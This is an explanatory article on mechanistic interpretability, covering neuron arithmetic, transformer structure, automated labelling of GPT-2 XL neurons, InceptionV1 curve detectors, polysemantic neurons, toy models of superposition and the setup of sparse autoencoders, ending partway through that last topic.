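# From single neurons to groups of features: how far large neural networks can be understood

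## Neurons, networks and what it means to understand them

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what happens inside a trained neural network. A neural network is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on numbers set during training. The language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks. The people who build a network have all of its numbers and can run it as often as they like, but they mostly can't explain how those numbers produce a French translation, a working computer program or a refusal. Mechanistic interpretability looks for that explanation by studying the network's internal computation, not only its outputs. Researchers in the field began by studying one neuron at a time and later turned to patterns spread over many neurons. In 2026 they are again arguing about which of the two is the better unit of analysis.

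### The parts of a network

A neuron in such a network takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and another number called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed rule called the activation function. The result is a single number, the neuron's activation on that input. One common activation function, ReLU, turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

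Take a neuron with two inputs, weights of 2 and −1, and a bias of −0.5. Give it the inputs 1 and 0.5:

(2 × 1) + (−1 × 0.5) − 0.5 = 1

The total is positive, so the activation is 1. If the inputs are 0 and 1 instead, the total is −1.5, which ReLU turns into 0. The neuron is active whenever twice the first input exceeds the second by more than 0.5. This describes its arithmetic completely, but we still don't know what the neuron is for, because the sum doesn't show what the two inputs stand for or what happens to the output afterwards.

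A layer is a set of neurons that share the same inputs, each with its own weights. *Neuron Interpretation*, a page of course notes (Feucht and Bau, 2024), gives an example of a layer of three neurons with the inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. Their activations are 0.67, 1.57 and 0 (the third neuron's total was about −3 before ReLU), which become the inputs of the next layer. The weights and biases of all the layers make up most of the network's parameters, which stay fixed once training ends, while activations change with every input.

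The GPT-2 language models, which OpenAI released in 2019 and interpretability researchers have studied heavily since, use a smoother rule than ReLU, called GeLU. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes GeLU as multiplying the total *x* by Φ(*x*), the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. Unlike a ReLU neuron, a GPT-2 neuron can therefore have a slightly negative output. Under GeLU, the neuron above would give about 0.84 instead of 1, and about −0.10 instead of 0.

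### How a transformer passes information along

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It first turns each token into a list of numbers, 1,600 of them in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. This list is the starting value of the residual stream, a running state that the model keeps for each position in the text. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, write one block of a transformer as two additions, with *h* for the state of the stream:

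*h′* = *h* + Attention(*h*)

*h″* = *h′* + MLP(*h′*)

The attention layer moves information between positions. Its several heads work in parallel, and each computes how much to draw from every earlier position and what to copy from there. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer then works on each position separately, and it contains the transformer's neurons, in the sense of the worked example. After the last block, a final step converts the state at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and then turns those scores into probabilities.

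*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel between layers that does no processing of its own. Each layer adds its output to the stream, so the final state is the original token's numbers plus the contributions of every attention head and MLP layer. Even with no layers, the numbers for "Barack" can directly raise the score of "Obama", which often follows it. A prediction that depends on a name three sentences back needs attention to bring information about that name forward. Whatever a layer adds to the stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it by adding the negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons do this.

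GPT-2 XL, already a small model by the standards of 2021, gives a sense of the scale. According to *Neuropsychology of AI* (2024), it has about 1.5 billion parameters in 48 layers, each with 25 attention heads and 6,400 MLP neurons. Each of the 307,200 neurons has 1,600 input weights and 1,600 output weights, which determine what it adds to the stream. The MLP neurons therefore account for about 983 million parameters, almost two thirds of the model. The stream is only 1,600 numbers wide. By the halfway point, 153,600 neurons have added to it, 96 for each number it can hold, so their contributions inevitably overlap.

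Researchers looked to neurons first for a mathematical reason. The activation function acts on each neuron's total separately, so each neuron is a distinct step in the computation. The 1,600 numbers of the residual stream are not distinct in this way, because one could rotate the stream's coordinate system, adjust the weights around it to match, and leave the model's behavior unchanged. But a distinct step need not be a meaningful one, and many neurons turned out to be polysemantic, which means they respond to things that seem unrelated.

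### Visible but not understood

Every number in a neural network is available, but understanding the network still takes research because training, rather than a person, sets those numbers. As Barez and colleagues put it, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". During training, a procedure called gradient descent compares the model's prediction with the token that came next and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text, and no one assigns a role to any neuron.

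The people who write an ordinary program have purposes for its parts, and even in tangled code, the names and structure show some of those purposes. A trained network has no such clues. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares researchers who study these networks to a physicist who knows every particle and force perfectly and can move any atom at will, but still has to work out why the weather behaves as it does. The paper uses the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it, and the physical implementation of that algorithm. Researchers can inspect a neural network's implementation completely, but they have to discover its goal and algorithm by experiment.

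A network's outputs can look right even when the obvious guess about its method is wrong. Researchers trained a small transformer to do modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. A person would add and then subtract twelve, but the network used a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) recount in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers understood this strategy only in retrospect. Similarly, some image classifiers identify fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them.

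So understanding a network must mean something other than having its parameters. Ayonrinde and Jaburi tie understanding to compression. In their account, an explanation uses regularities to give a shorter description from which one could reproduce or predict the behaviour. They admit that shortness isn't enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original and no easier to understand. A person must also be able to use the description. People may want to use it for quite different things, and claims to have understood part of a network range from very modest to enormous. Three achievements in particular need separate names, because each requires its own evidence.

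### Saying what a part responds to

The most modest kind of understanding is a correct description of the inputs that activate a neuron or some other part of the model. The evidence is observational. Researchers run the model on a large amount of text, record the activations and look for what the inputs with the strongest activations have in common. A fair test checks both whether inputs that fit the description activate the neuron and whether inputs that activate the neuron fit the description.

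OpenAI's 2023 paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models* describes how GPT-4, then the company's strongest model, wrote a short label for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 also used each label to guess the neuron's activations on sample texts, and the label's score was the correlation between the guessed and actual activations. Most labels scored poorly, but over 1,000 scored at least 0.8.

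In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of these top-scoring labels. The neuron was active 64 per cent of the time when the test text contained something its label covered, and the label covered the text only half of the time when the neuron was active. A neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Another, labelled for the word "most", was active on it in "most people" but not in "the most talented artist".

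Such labels could score above 0.8 because the scoring used only ten texts per neuron, five with its highest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The label is half wrong, but the error shows up only if "2001" occurs in one of the five random texts, which it almost never will. Among the 300 labels, Huang and colleagues found practically no relation between OpenAI's score and accuracy in their own test (a correlation of −0.1). The labels still had some value as hypotheses, since GPT-4's labels scored 0.56 on the combined measure of accuracy, while labels paired with neurons at random scored zero.

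### Showing what a part causes

Even a label that passed in both directions would only describe a correlation. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might help the model capitalise the next word, or it might count sentences, and its activations would be the same in either case. The activation might also have no effect on later parts of the network. A network can contain information without using it, just as the temperature of a car's bonnet carries information about the engine but doesn't help drive the wheels.

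To tell these cases apart, researchers have to intervene by changing the activation, letting everything else run as usual, and seeing what happens to the output. Feucht and Bau describe an early example from a network that classifies photographs of scenes. One of its units was active on snow, and setting that unit to zero reduced accuracy on the class "ski resort" by 9 to 10 per cent. In a second network, which generates pictures, switching on the units for doors made it draw extra doors, but only where a door made sense and never in the sky. The effect of a unit therefore depends on what the rest of the network is doing, so an intervention in one context supports a causal claim about that context but not automatically about others.

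Huang and colleagues put the GPT-2 labels to a test of this sort. In their example, a model can correctly complete the prompt "The year after 2023 is", and one of its neurons is labelled "years". To test the label, one runs the model on the prompt but replaces that neuron's activation with its value on a different input, such as one with "college" in place of the year. If the neuron carries the year to the answer, the answer should change accordingly. They found no evidence that the neurons played the causal part that their labels suggested, so even the best-scoring labels could not be read as causal explanations. The neurons may still contribute, because a concept that many neurons carry together may survive the loss of any one of them. Huang and colleagues themselves suspect that the important structure is distributed in this way.

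A single successful intervention isn't enough either. Barez and colleagues list three properties to measure before crediting a set of parts with a behaviour. *Necessity* is the share of performance lost when those parts are removed. *Sufficiency* is the share that remains when only those parts are working. *Specificity* is the effect on the behaviour in question as a fraction of the summed effects on that behaviour and a set of others. For example, if removing the parts cuts a model's accuracy on a set of questions from 90 to 30 per cent, their necessity is 1 − 30/90, or about 0.67. If the model scores 45 per cent with only those parts working, their sufficiency is 45/90, or 0.5. These parts matter a good deal, but about half of the performance also depends on others. If removing them also badly damages the model's grammar, specificity is low, and the parts may serve many behaviours rather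 than these questions in particular. The same measurements on an equal number of randomly chosen parts provide a baseline, since damage of any kind tends to make a network worse.

### Full comprehension

Everything discussed so far concerns part of a network or a single behaviour, and a tested account of either is partial understanding. Full understanding would be an account that covers everything the network does and that people can follow and check.

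To show that a network is fully understood, an explanation would have to leave no substantial part of its behaviour unexplained, including behaviour on inputs that nobody thought to try. It would also have to match the network step by step, since two different algorithms can give the same answers throughout a test. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this closer match "explanatory faithfulness". People would also have to be able to use the explanation. Barez and colleagues propose measuring whether a person who has it predicts the model's behaviour on new inputs better than a person without it. Finally, any claim of full comprehension has to state what level of detail it aims at, because the most precise explanation of GPT-2 XL is a copy of its 1.5 billion parameters, which would not help anyone understand it.

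No one has come close to fully understanding a large language model. Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the field was "a very long way" from it, and five years later Barez and colleagues still describe mechanistic explanations as often incomplete. When researchers find one mechanism behind a behaviour, they often can't tell whether it is the only one. Most methods for tracing a computation explain the choice of a single token, but the behaviours people care about unfold over hundreds. Barez and colleagues regard these as open problems rather than fundamental barriers. Others disagree, at least about systems far more capable than their makers.

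How much the shortfall matters depends on the purpose. For Sharkey and colleagues, understanding a network means knowing its mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour or reach some other practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely. A partial account can be enough for that, but it is much less useful for showing that something is absent. One good intervention can establish that a network uses a certain mechanism, whereas a claim that it has no hidden mechanism covers all the parts that nobody has yet explained.

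## Reading one neuron at a time

Researchers learned to read single neurons mainly on image classifiers, networks that name what a photograph shows. Images suit this work because a person can look at dozens of photographs at once and see what they have in common. Researchers most often studied InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, which Google researchers published in 2014. It has only 6.8 million parameters and learned from ImageNet, a collection of about a million labelled photographs. Each of its neurons applies the same weights to one small patch of the image after another, producing a map of activations with high values wherever a patch contains what the neuron responds to.

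### Finding what activates a neuron

The simplest method is to run the network on a large collection of photographs and look at the few that activate a neuron most. It's quick, but photographs show several things at once. If a neuron's top twenty images all show a dog on grass, you can't tell from them whether it responds to the dog, the grass or the texture of fur.

Feature visualisation avoids this problem by generating an image that activates the neuron strongly. The procedure starts from random noise, calculates which small change to each pixel would raise the neuron's activation, and adjusts all the pixels accordingly. It repeats this many times. Training uses the same kind of calculation but changes the weights instead of the image. Without further constraints, the procedure can produce a pattern that activates the neuron strongly but looks meaningless to a person. Researchers therefore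 shift and rotate the image slightly between steps, which favours shapes that still activate the neuron after small movements.

Everything in the finished picture is there because it increased the neuron's activation. The picture is therefore causal evidence of what activates the neuron, but it doesn't show how the neuron affects the network's answer. It may also activate the neuron more strongly than any real photograph would.

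Both methods still need a person to look at the images and name what they see. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced that judgement with a measurement. They used a collection of images in which people had outlined objects, parts, materials and colours. For each neuron, they marked the places where its activation was in its top 0.5 per cent, and compared the marked area with the outlines for every concept. The score for a concept is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the marked area for a neuron is 300 pixels, the outlines of lamps cover 500, and 200 pixels belong to both. Together they cover 600 pixels, so the score for "lamp" is 200/600, or 0.33. The highest-scoring concept became the neuron's label if its score over the whole collection was above 0.04.

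With such a low threshold, the method could label a neuron "lamp" even if most of the neuron's strong activations fell on something else. It also ignored the other 99.5 per cent of the neuron's activations and could only find concepts that somebody had outlined.

### The curve detectors

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, then at OpenAI, took the opposite approach in *Zoom In* (2020) and studied a few neurons in great detail. They proposed examining neurons one by one, much as early biologists had examined cells. After what they describe as thousands of hours of study, they believed that most neurons in InceptionV1, or else other directions (weighted combinations of neurons in the same layer), could be understood. Many of their colleagues doubted it. Some thought that image classifiers responded mainly to texture, and that researchers had misinterpreted the neurons that seemed to detect objects.

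Their best evidence came from a family of neurons in an early layer. Each responds to a curved line or boundary with a radius of about 60 pixels, at one orientation. Feature visualisation of these neurons produced curves. The photographs that activated them most contained curves at the expected orientation, while those that activated them moderately contained rougher curves or curves at slightly the wrong angle. The researchers also drew artificial curves with different orientations, curvatures and backgrounds. Each neuron again responded only near its own orientation, and not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. When they rotated a photograph, one neuron's activation fell as the next neuron's rose.

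The evidence so far concerns what activates the neurons, and the rest came from the weights. A curve detector takes much of its input from cruder curve detectors in the layer before. The weights between an early detector and a later one with the same orientation form a small grid, with the positive weights along an arc. A short piece of curve at any point on the arc therefore increases the later neuron's activation if it runs in the right direction. Early detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights, so they reduce its activation. In the layers that follow, neurons for circles and spirals use the curve detectors in the way one would expect.

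As a final test, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, replaced the trained weights with ones they set by hand, following their own account of how the neurons worked. The handmade neurons came close to the originals across a range of curve radii and orientations. They are unlikely to have matched by luck, because an explanation that left out something important would have produced neurons that behaved differently.

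The team also looked at weak activations, which most work on single neurons ignores. In a companion article, *Curve Detectors*, they sorted photographs by how strongly each one activated a given neuron. Weak activations often came from edges and angles, which partly match a curve, so the same explanation covered them. They concluded that any second function the neurons had must be rare. Some small weights remained unexplained.

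Olah and colleagues had written that the family of curve-detecting neurons covered the full circle of orientations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) found gaps in that coverage, and more curve detectors that filled them. These were patterns of activation across several neurons, so nobody could have found them by examining each neuron separately.

Curves are also an easy case, because anyone might have guessed that a vision network would detect them. Olah and colleagues found another family of neurons that they hadn't expected, which respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and smooth, blurry areas on the other. This helps the network find the edge of an object against an out-of-focus background. A list of everyday concepts is unlikely to include this pattern, so a method like Network Dissection would have left these neurons unlabelled or mislabelled them.

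### The neuron for cats and cars

Neuron 55 in the layer mixed4e (4e:55) was hard to explain this way. It responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Feature visualisation produced the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no common shape behind them. Olah and colleagues therefore rejected the idea that the neuron was responding to a shared look, such as headlights that resemble eyes. They called such neurons polysemantic, and 4e:55 became the standard example.

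A neuron can respond to different-looking things without being polysemantic. InceptionV1 also has neurons that respond to dog heads facing either left or right. Over several layers, the network builds a separate series of detectors for each direction, and each series suppresses the other until a later neuron combines them. We can call what that neuron detects a "dog head", but we have no single name for cats and car fronts. Whether two things are unrelated is partly the observer's judgement, though, and researchers reopened the question for this neuron in 2026.

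There was also less evidence on 4e:55 than on curves. Feature visualisation shows what activates a neuron most, so it couldn't establish what moderate activations meant or how later layers used them.

Polysemantic neurons make the weights hard to read, which was a serious problem for the project. A positive weight between two curve detectors means that a piece of curve is evidence of a longer curve, but a weight from 4e:55 to a later neuron might concern cats, cars or both. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the weight between them combines 25 connections that researchers can't consider separately. They hoped to "unfold" such neurons into pure ones, and suspected that networks mix meanings to save space, an idea they called superposition.

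### Testing whether people can predict a neuron

Olah's team were experts who could spend weeks on a neuron. Other researchers wanted to know how much an ordinary viewer could learn from the pictures, so they borrowed a method from psychophysics, the branch of psychology that measures how people perceive things. In each trial, a participant sees nine images that activate a neuron strongly and nine that activate it weakly. The participant then sees two new photographs and picks the one that activates the neuron more strongly. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Two studies from 2021 found that feature visualisations helped people choose correctly, but no more than ordinary, strongly activating photographs did.

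Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), extended the test to nine networks, from GoogLeNet, the smallest, to ConvNeXt-B, which has 89 million parameters. They had good reason to expect the larger networks to be easier to read, since fewer features should have to share a neuron when there are more neurons. The researchers picked 84 neurons or similar units at random from each network and recruited at least 63 people per network through a crowdsourcing site. Each person completed 40 real trials, so 30 people judged every unit. The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks.

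People chose correctly about 80 per cent of the time for every network when the examples were real photographs, and less often when they were feature visualisations. Neither more parameters nor more training images improved the results, even though one pair of networks had trained on 400 million images instead of one million. The newest designs scored lower than GoogLeNet, which was then almost ten years old. Most of the differences between networks were too small to be statistically significant, so the result is stronger evidence that size didn't help than that it lowered scores.

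The 80 per cent score came from trials in which the two photographs were from the extreme ends of the neuron's range. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two of the networks with less extreme photographs, starting at the 99th percentile of activation. An image at that level still activates the neuron more than almost any other image in the collection. People understood the neuron well enough to recognise its very strongest inputs, but they did much worse on these photographs, and those who had only feature visualisations scored close to chance.

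Slightly weaker activations might have a different meaning from the strongest ones, which would make the harder test unfair. The researchers looked for a separate cluster of very strong activations and found only a single smooth distribution. This makes a difference in meaning less likely, although a smooth distribution could still contain more than one kind of image. Like the methods it tested, the experiment looked at one unit at a time, so it didn't show whether people would have done better with a combination of units. It also measured only whether people could predict activations, not what those activations cause.

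Much of the evidence comes from the top of a neuron's activation range, partly because testing is expensive. The researchers estimated that running their test on all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. Checking a label against a neuron's whole range costs far more. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) estimates about $600 to check one label for one neuron, if three people judge each of 50,000 images. For a few thousand neurons, the total can reach a million dollars.

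### Labelling GPT-2 XL by machine

Studying neurons by hand takes even more labour in language models. A person who spent ten minutes on each neuron in GPT-2 XL would need about 25 years of full-time work, so OpenAI's 2023 project used GPT-4 instead. OpenAI credits the idea to Nick Cammarata, who had earlier worked on the curve detectors.

The method had three steps, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe in detail in *Automated Interpretability*, a page of course notes. In the first step, explanation, the researchers ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts, chose the 20 that activated a neuron most, and showed them to GPT-4 with the activation for each token. GPT-4 then wrote a short description, such as "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment" (The Decoder, *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI*).

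GPT-4 then simulated the neuron by guessing its activations from the description alone. The description's score was the correlation between these guesses and the real activations. A score of 1 means the guesses rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real values, and 0 means they have no such relation.

Suppose a neuron is active on the word "stop" only when it follows "don't", but is labeled just "the word 'stop'". On a text of four tokens that includes "don't stop", the neuron's activations might be 0, 10, 0 and 0. Guesses based on the label would match them exactly, giving a score of 1. If the fourth token is another "stop", without "don't" before it, the guess for it is also 10 but the real activation is still 0, so the score falls to 0.58. Without that second "stop", the score would not show that the label is too broad. The research group EleutherAI uses a similar example to argue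 that this kind of scoring rates overly broad labels too highly.

OpenAI also had a stricter score, which took account of the neuron's effect on the model. The researchers replaced the real activations with GPT-4's guesses and measured how far GPT-2's predictions for the next token moved. They compared this with the movement when they replaced the activations with the neuron's average:

score = 1 − (change caused by the guesses ÷ change caused by the average)

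If the average shifts the predictions by 0.10 and the guesses shift them by 0.04, the score is 0.6. The score shows whether a label captures the variation that matters to the output, but not what the neuron contributes. It also took a lot of computation, so OpenAI mostly relied on the correlation.

Only about one neuron in 180 had a label that scored at least 0.8, according to a later count by Huang and colleagues, which is higher than the one in OpenAI's announcement. Atkinson and Feucht report that the average score was 0.147 in layer 10, which OpenAI used for comparisons. Scores were lower in later layers and fell sharply when OpenAI tried the method on larger models. OpenAI added that most of the well-explained neurons weren't very interesting.

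### What the low scores meant

One possible reason was that GPT-4 wasn't good enough at explaining neurons. OpenAI had some evidence for this. People wrote better explanations than GPT-4, larger models wrote better ones than smaller models, and scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its label after seeing the neuron's activations on them. A later system called MAIA let a model design its own experiments on image networks, by generating or editing pictures and checking how the neuron responded. Atkinson and Feucht write that human judges slightly preferred MAIA's descriptions to those written by people in a test on artificial neurons whose meaning the researchers knew in advance.

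Short English phrases may also be a bad way to describe a neuron. Huang and colleagues found that more than 30 per cent of the GPT-2 labels contain the words "related to", and it is often unclear what such a label predicts. For example, it is unclear whether a neuron labelled "pizza and related food items" should be active on "mozzarella", which makes the label hard to prove wrong. OpenAI itself raised the possibility that some neurons represent a single concept for which people have no word.

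The third explanation was that single neurons were the wrong thing to label, and OpenAI tested this too. The researchers took a random direction in layer 10, which is a weighted combination of neurons, and had GPT-4 label it. They then adjusted the weights to bring the direction's activation closer to GPT-4's guesses, and repeated the process several times. The resulting directions had an average score of 0.718, higher than about 98.5 per cent of the neurons. The comparison wasn't equal, because the procedure searched for directions that score well and the neurons weren't chosen that way. The model also may not use a direction that is easy to describe.

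Huang and colleagues found more evidence for the third explanation when they tested whether groups of neurons matched a label better than single neurons. They trained a simple classifier to detect a label's concept from neuron activations. On their combined measure of accuracy, the classifier scored 0.29 with one random neuron and 0.60 with one chosen by its label. With sixteen neurons, it scored 0.69 with a random group and 0.73 with a chosen group. Information about a concept was spread so widely that, with enough neurons, the choice of neurons hardly mattered.

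This still left open whether the model used the information, so Huang and colleagues also swapped the activations of whole groups of neurons between prompts. Groups chosen by GPT-4's labels changed the model's answers about as much as random groups of the same size, except for labels about numbers, which did somewhat better. Groups chosen by directly measuring which neurons tracked the concept had a far larger effect. In the first layer, the fifth of the 6,400 neurons that tracked the concept best accounted for 80 per cent of this effect. But the researchers found no task in which swapping a single neuron's activation changed the answer.

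## Why one concept may be spread over several neurons

Huang and colleagues found concepts spread over many neurons in GPT-2. A network might do this because it has more features to represent than neurons. According to the superposition hypothesis, it represents each feature as its own direction, a weighted combination of neurons, and these directions overlap. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks and showed this happening in them.

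A layer with *n* neurons can have at most *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles can grow exponentially with *n*. Features that use these directions interfere with one another, because each active feature looks like a slight activation of the features it overlaps with. This interference does little harm if the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because overlapping features are then rarely active together. For example, most patches of a photograph contain no dog's head, and most words in a text don't refer to Martin Luther King.

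### Three features on two neurons

The toy network takes a list of feature values, squeezes it through a smaller number of neurons and tries to recover the original list:

*h* = *Wx*

*x′* = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

Here *x* is the list of *n* feature values, *h* holds the activations of the *m* middle neurons, and *x′* is the recovered list. *W* is a table of weights with one column for each feature, and column *W*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*. *W*ᵀ is *W* with its rows and columns swapped, so the output for feature *i* measures how far *h* points along *W*ᵢ. *b* holds one bias per feature. The middle neurons have no ReLU, so their activations can be negative.

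The researchers generated the features themselves. Each feature is zero with probability *S*, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training reduces the total error

*L* = Σ *I*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *x′*ᵢ)²

over all features and inputs, where *I*ᵢ is the importance of feature *i*, or how heavily an error on it counts.

Take three features and two neurons. If the features are equally important and equally sparse, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with 120 degrees between any two directions. Feature 1 can point along (1, 0), feature 2 along (−0.5, 0.87) and feature 3 along (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose that only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, and that the biases are zero. The two neurons then have activations of 1 and 0. The total for feature 1 is 1, and the total for feature 2 is

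(−0.5 × 1) + (0.87 × 0) = −0.5

Feature 3 also gets −0.5. ReLU turns both negative totals into zero, so the output is 1, 0, 0, which is exactly right.

When features 1 and 2 are both active, their directions add up to activations of 0.5 and 0.87. The output for feature 1 is its own 1 minus 0.5 from feature 2, which leaves 0.5. The output for feature 2 is also 0.5. The value for feature 3 is −1, which becomes zero. The output therefore has the right two features, but at half their strength. If all three features are active, their directions cancel and every output is zero.

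How much this matters depends on how often features coincide. Suppose each feature is either 0 or 1, and is active with probability *p* independently of the others. Without sharing, the network could give features 1 and 2 a neuron each and always output *p* for feature 3, for an average squared error of *p*(1 − *p*). The triangle's average squared error is 1.5*p*² + 1.5*p*³, which is lower when *p* is less than one third. For features that are active 1 per cent of the time, the error is about 0.00015 with sharing and 0.0099 without it. For features that are active half the time, it is about 0.56 with sharing and 0.25 without it.

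This scheme depends on the ReLU at the output. Without it, the totals of −0.5 would remain as errors even with one feature active. Elhage and colleagues found that a network without the ReLU represents only the *m* most important features and ignores the rest. The ReLU also explains the wide angles. Negative interference causes no error when only one feature is active, so training tends to place directions more than 90 degrees apart. Where small positive interference is unavoidable, a slightly negative bias can push it below zero too.

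### When features share neurons

In another experiment, Elhage and colleagues gave a network with two neurons five features of different importance. When all the features were always present, the network stored only the two most important, in directions at right angles to each other. At 80 per cent sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

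They then separated the effects of sparsity and importance using the smallest network possible, with two features and one neuron. They varied the importance of one feature from a tenth of the other's to ten times as much. Depending on sparsity and relative importance, the network dropped that feature, used the neuron for it alone, or stored both features with weights of 1 and −1. The features shared the neuron only when they were sparse, because two active features of equal value cancel out. The best solution switched abruptly between these arrangements as sparsity and importance changed.

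In later toy experiments from *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), some features were more frequent than others, and the network represented the frequent ones better. Most features had a direction with a length close to 1, meaning the network had stored them, or close to 0, meaning it had dropped them. Changing weight decay, a training setting that shrinks weights, changed the amount of superposition. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) treats all features as equally important and describes a regime in which features overlap and the network still has to drop some.

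The directions a network gives its features also depend on which features occur together. Elhage and colleagues found that features that always appeared together tended to get directions at right angles, while features that never did tended to get opposite ones. This may explain why polysemantic neurons mix things that seem unrelated to us. Unrelated things seldom appear together, so representing them with the same neuron causes little interference.

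### Why a feature is not a cluster of neurons

Different concepts can share the same neurons, so a network's neurons don't divide into separate groups, one for each concept. In the triangle, features 2 and 3 use the same two neurons and differ only in the sign of the weight on the second one. To tell them apart, you need to know the weights as well as which neurons are involved.

A larger example has ten features and five neurons, with a ReLU on the neurons, which makes features more likely to align with individual neurons during training. When the features were common, each neuron represented one feature. When they were less common, some neurons still represented one feature while others were polysemantic. When each feature was active no more than 4 per cent of the time, every feature corresponded to a pair of neurons. Five neurons form exactly ten pairs, so if each feature has its own pair,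 each neuron helps represent four features, and the neurons can't be divided into separate groups for different features.

A feature is a pattern of weights over a group of neurons, and most of those neurons also belong to other patterns. Some weights can be negative, and the feature lowers the activations of those neurons. When several features are active, their patterns add together.

Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with 40 neurons to calculate the absolute value of each of 100 features. At some levels of sparsity, many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for several others. Nearly all of such a neuron's strongest activations would come from its main feature, while its weaker activations would have mixed causes. Researchers had seen the same pattern in real language models.

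### What toy networks establish about real ones

Superposition is an established fact in the toy networks, because the researchers knew all the features in advance. The experiments show that ordinary training can produce it, and that a network can calculate with overlapping features as well as store them. But the researchers also made the features sparse, supplied more of them than there were neurons, and in most runs made them independent of one another. The experiments don't show whether language models meet these conditions. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and they suspected that the neat geometry was partly peculiar to their setup.

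They argued that the toy results apply to real networks because the results fit what researchers had already seen there. InceptionV1, for instance, has a larger share of polysemantic neurons in its later layers. Those layers detect more specific, rarer things, such as floppy ears rather than edges, so the theory would predict more sharing there. This agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out other causes.

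Polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) give an example with one neuron that is either on or off. Suppose a text is always in one of four equally likely situations, A, B, C or D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron is on only for A, the network predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise has to guess among three tokens. Its average loss, a measure of how little probability it gave to the correct token, is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the network always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, even though there are no other neurons for it to share a pattern with. Bricken's team had hoped to build language models without superposition, but when they trained networks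 whose neurons mostly activated one at a time, the neurons were still polysemantic. In 2026, critics argued that superposition was the wrong explanation.

Real networks also don't come with a list of features to check against, and researchers don't agree on what a feature is. Elhage and colleagues used a working definition, which they admitted was slightly circular: a feature is a property that a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron to. To learn more, researchers needed a way to look for features in a trained language model.

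### How a sparse autoencoder works

If the hypothesis is right, a layer's activations on any token are the sum of a few feature directions, each multiplied by how active that feature is. Researchers want to recover these directions from the activations alone. There are more features than neurons, so without further information the problem has many solutions. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) points out that superposition is worthwhile only if features are rarely active, which suggests looking for a set of directions in which only a few are needed to account for the activations on each token.

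A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to do this. Its encoder turns the activations into a longer list of features, and its decoder turns the features back into activations:

*f* = ReLU(*W*ₑ(*x* − *b*_d) + *b*ₑ)

*x̂* = *W*_d *f* + *b*_d

This time *x* is the list of the layer's *n* activations on one token. The autoencoder first subtracts *b*_d, a learned baseline of *n* numbers. It then multiplies the result by *W*ₑ, the encoder's table of weights, which has one row for each of *m* features. This gives one total per feature, to which the encoder adds that feature's bias from the list *b*ₑ. ReLU then sets any negative totals to zero. The resulting list, *f*, contains the *m* feature activations, most of which should be zero.

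The decoder's table, *W*_d, has one column for each feature. Each column is that feature's direction, with one weight for every neuron. The decoder multiplies each column by its feature's activation, adds the results and then adds back the baseline. This gives *x̂*, the reconstruction of *x*.

Training adjusts all these weights and biases to make the following loss as small as possible, on average over a large number of tokens:

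*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*f*‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, based on the squared differences between the real and reconstructed activations. The second is the sparsity penalty, where ‖*f*‖₁ is the sum of the feature activations and researchers choose λ to set how much this sum counts. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction less accurate.

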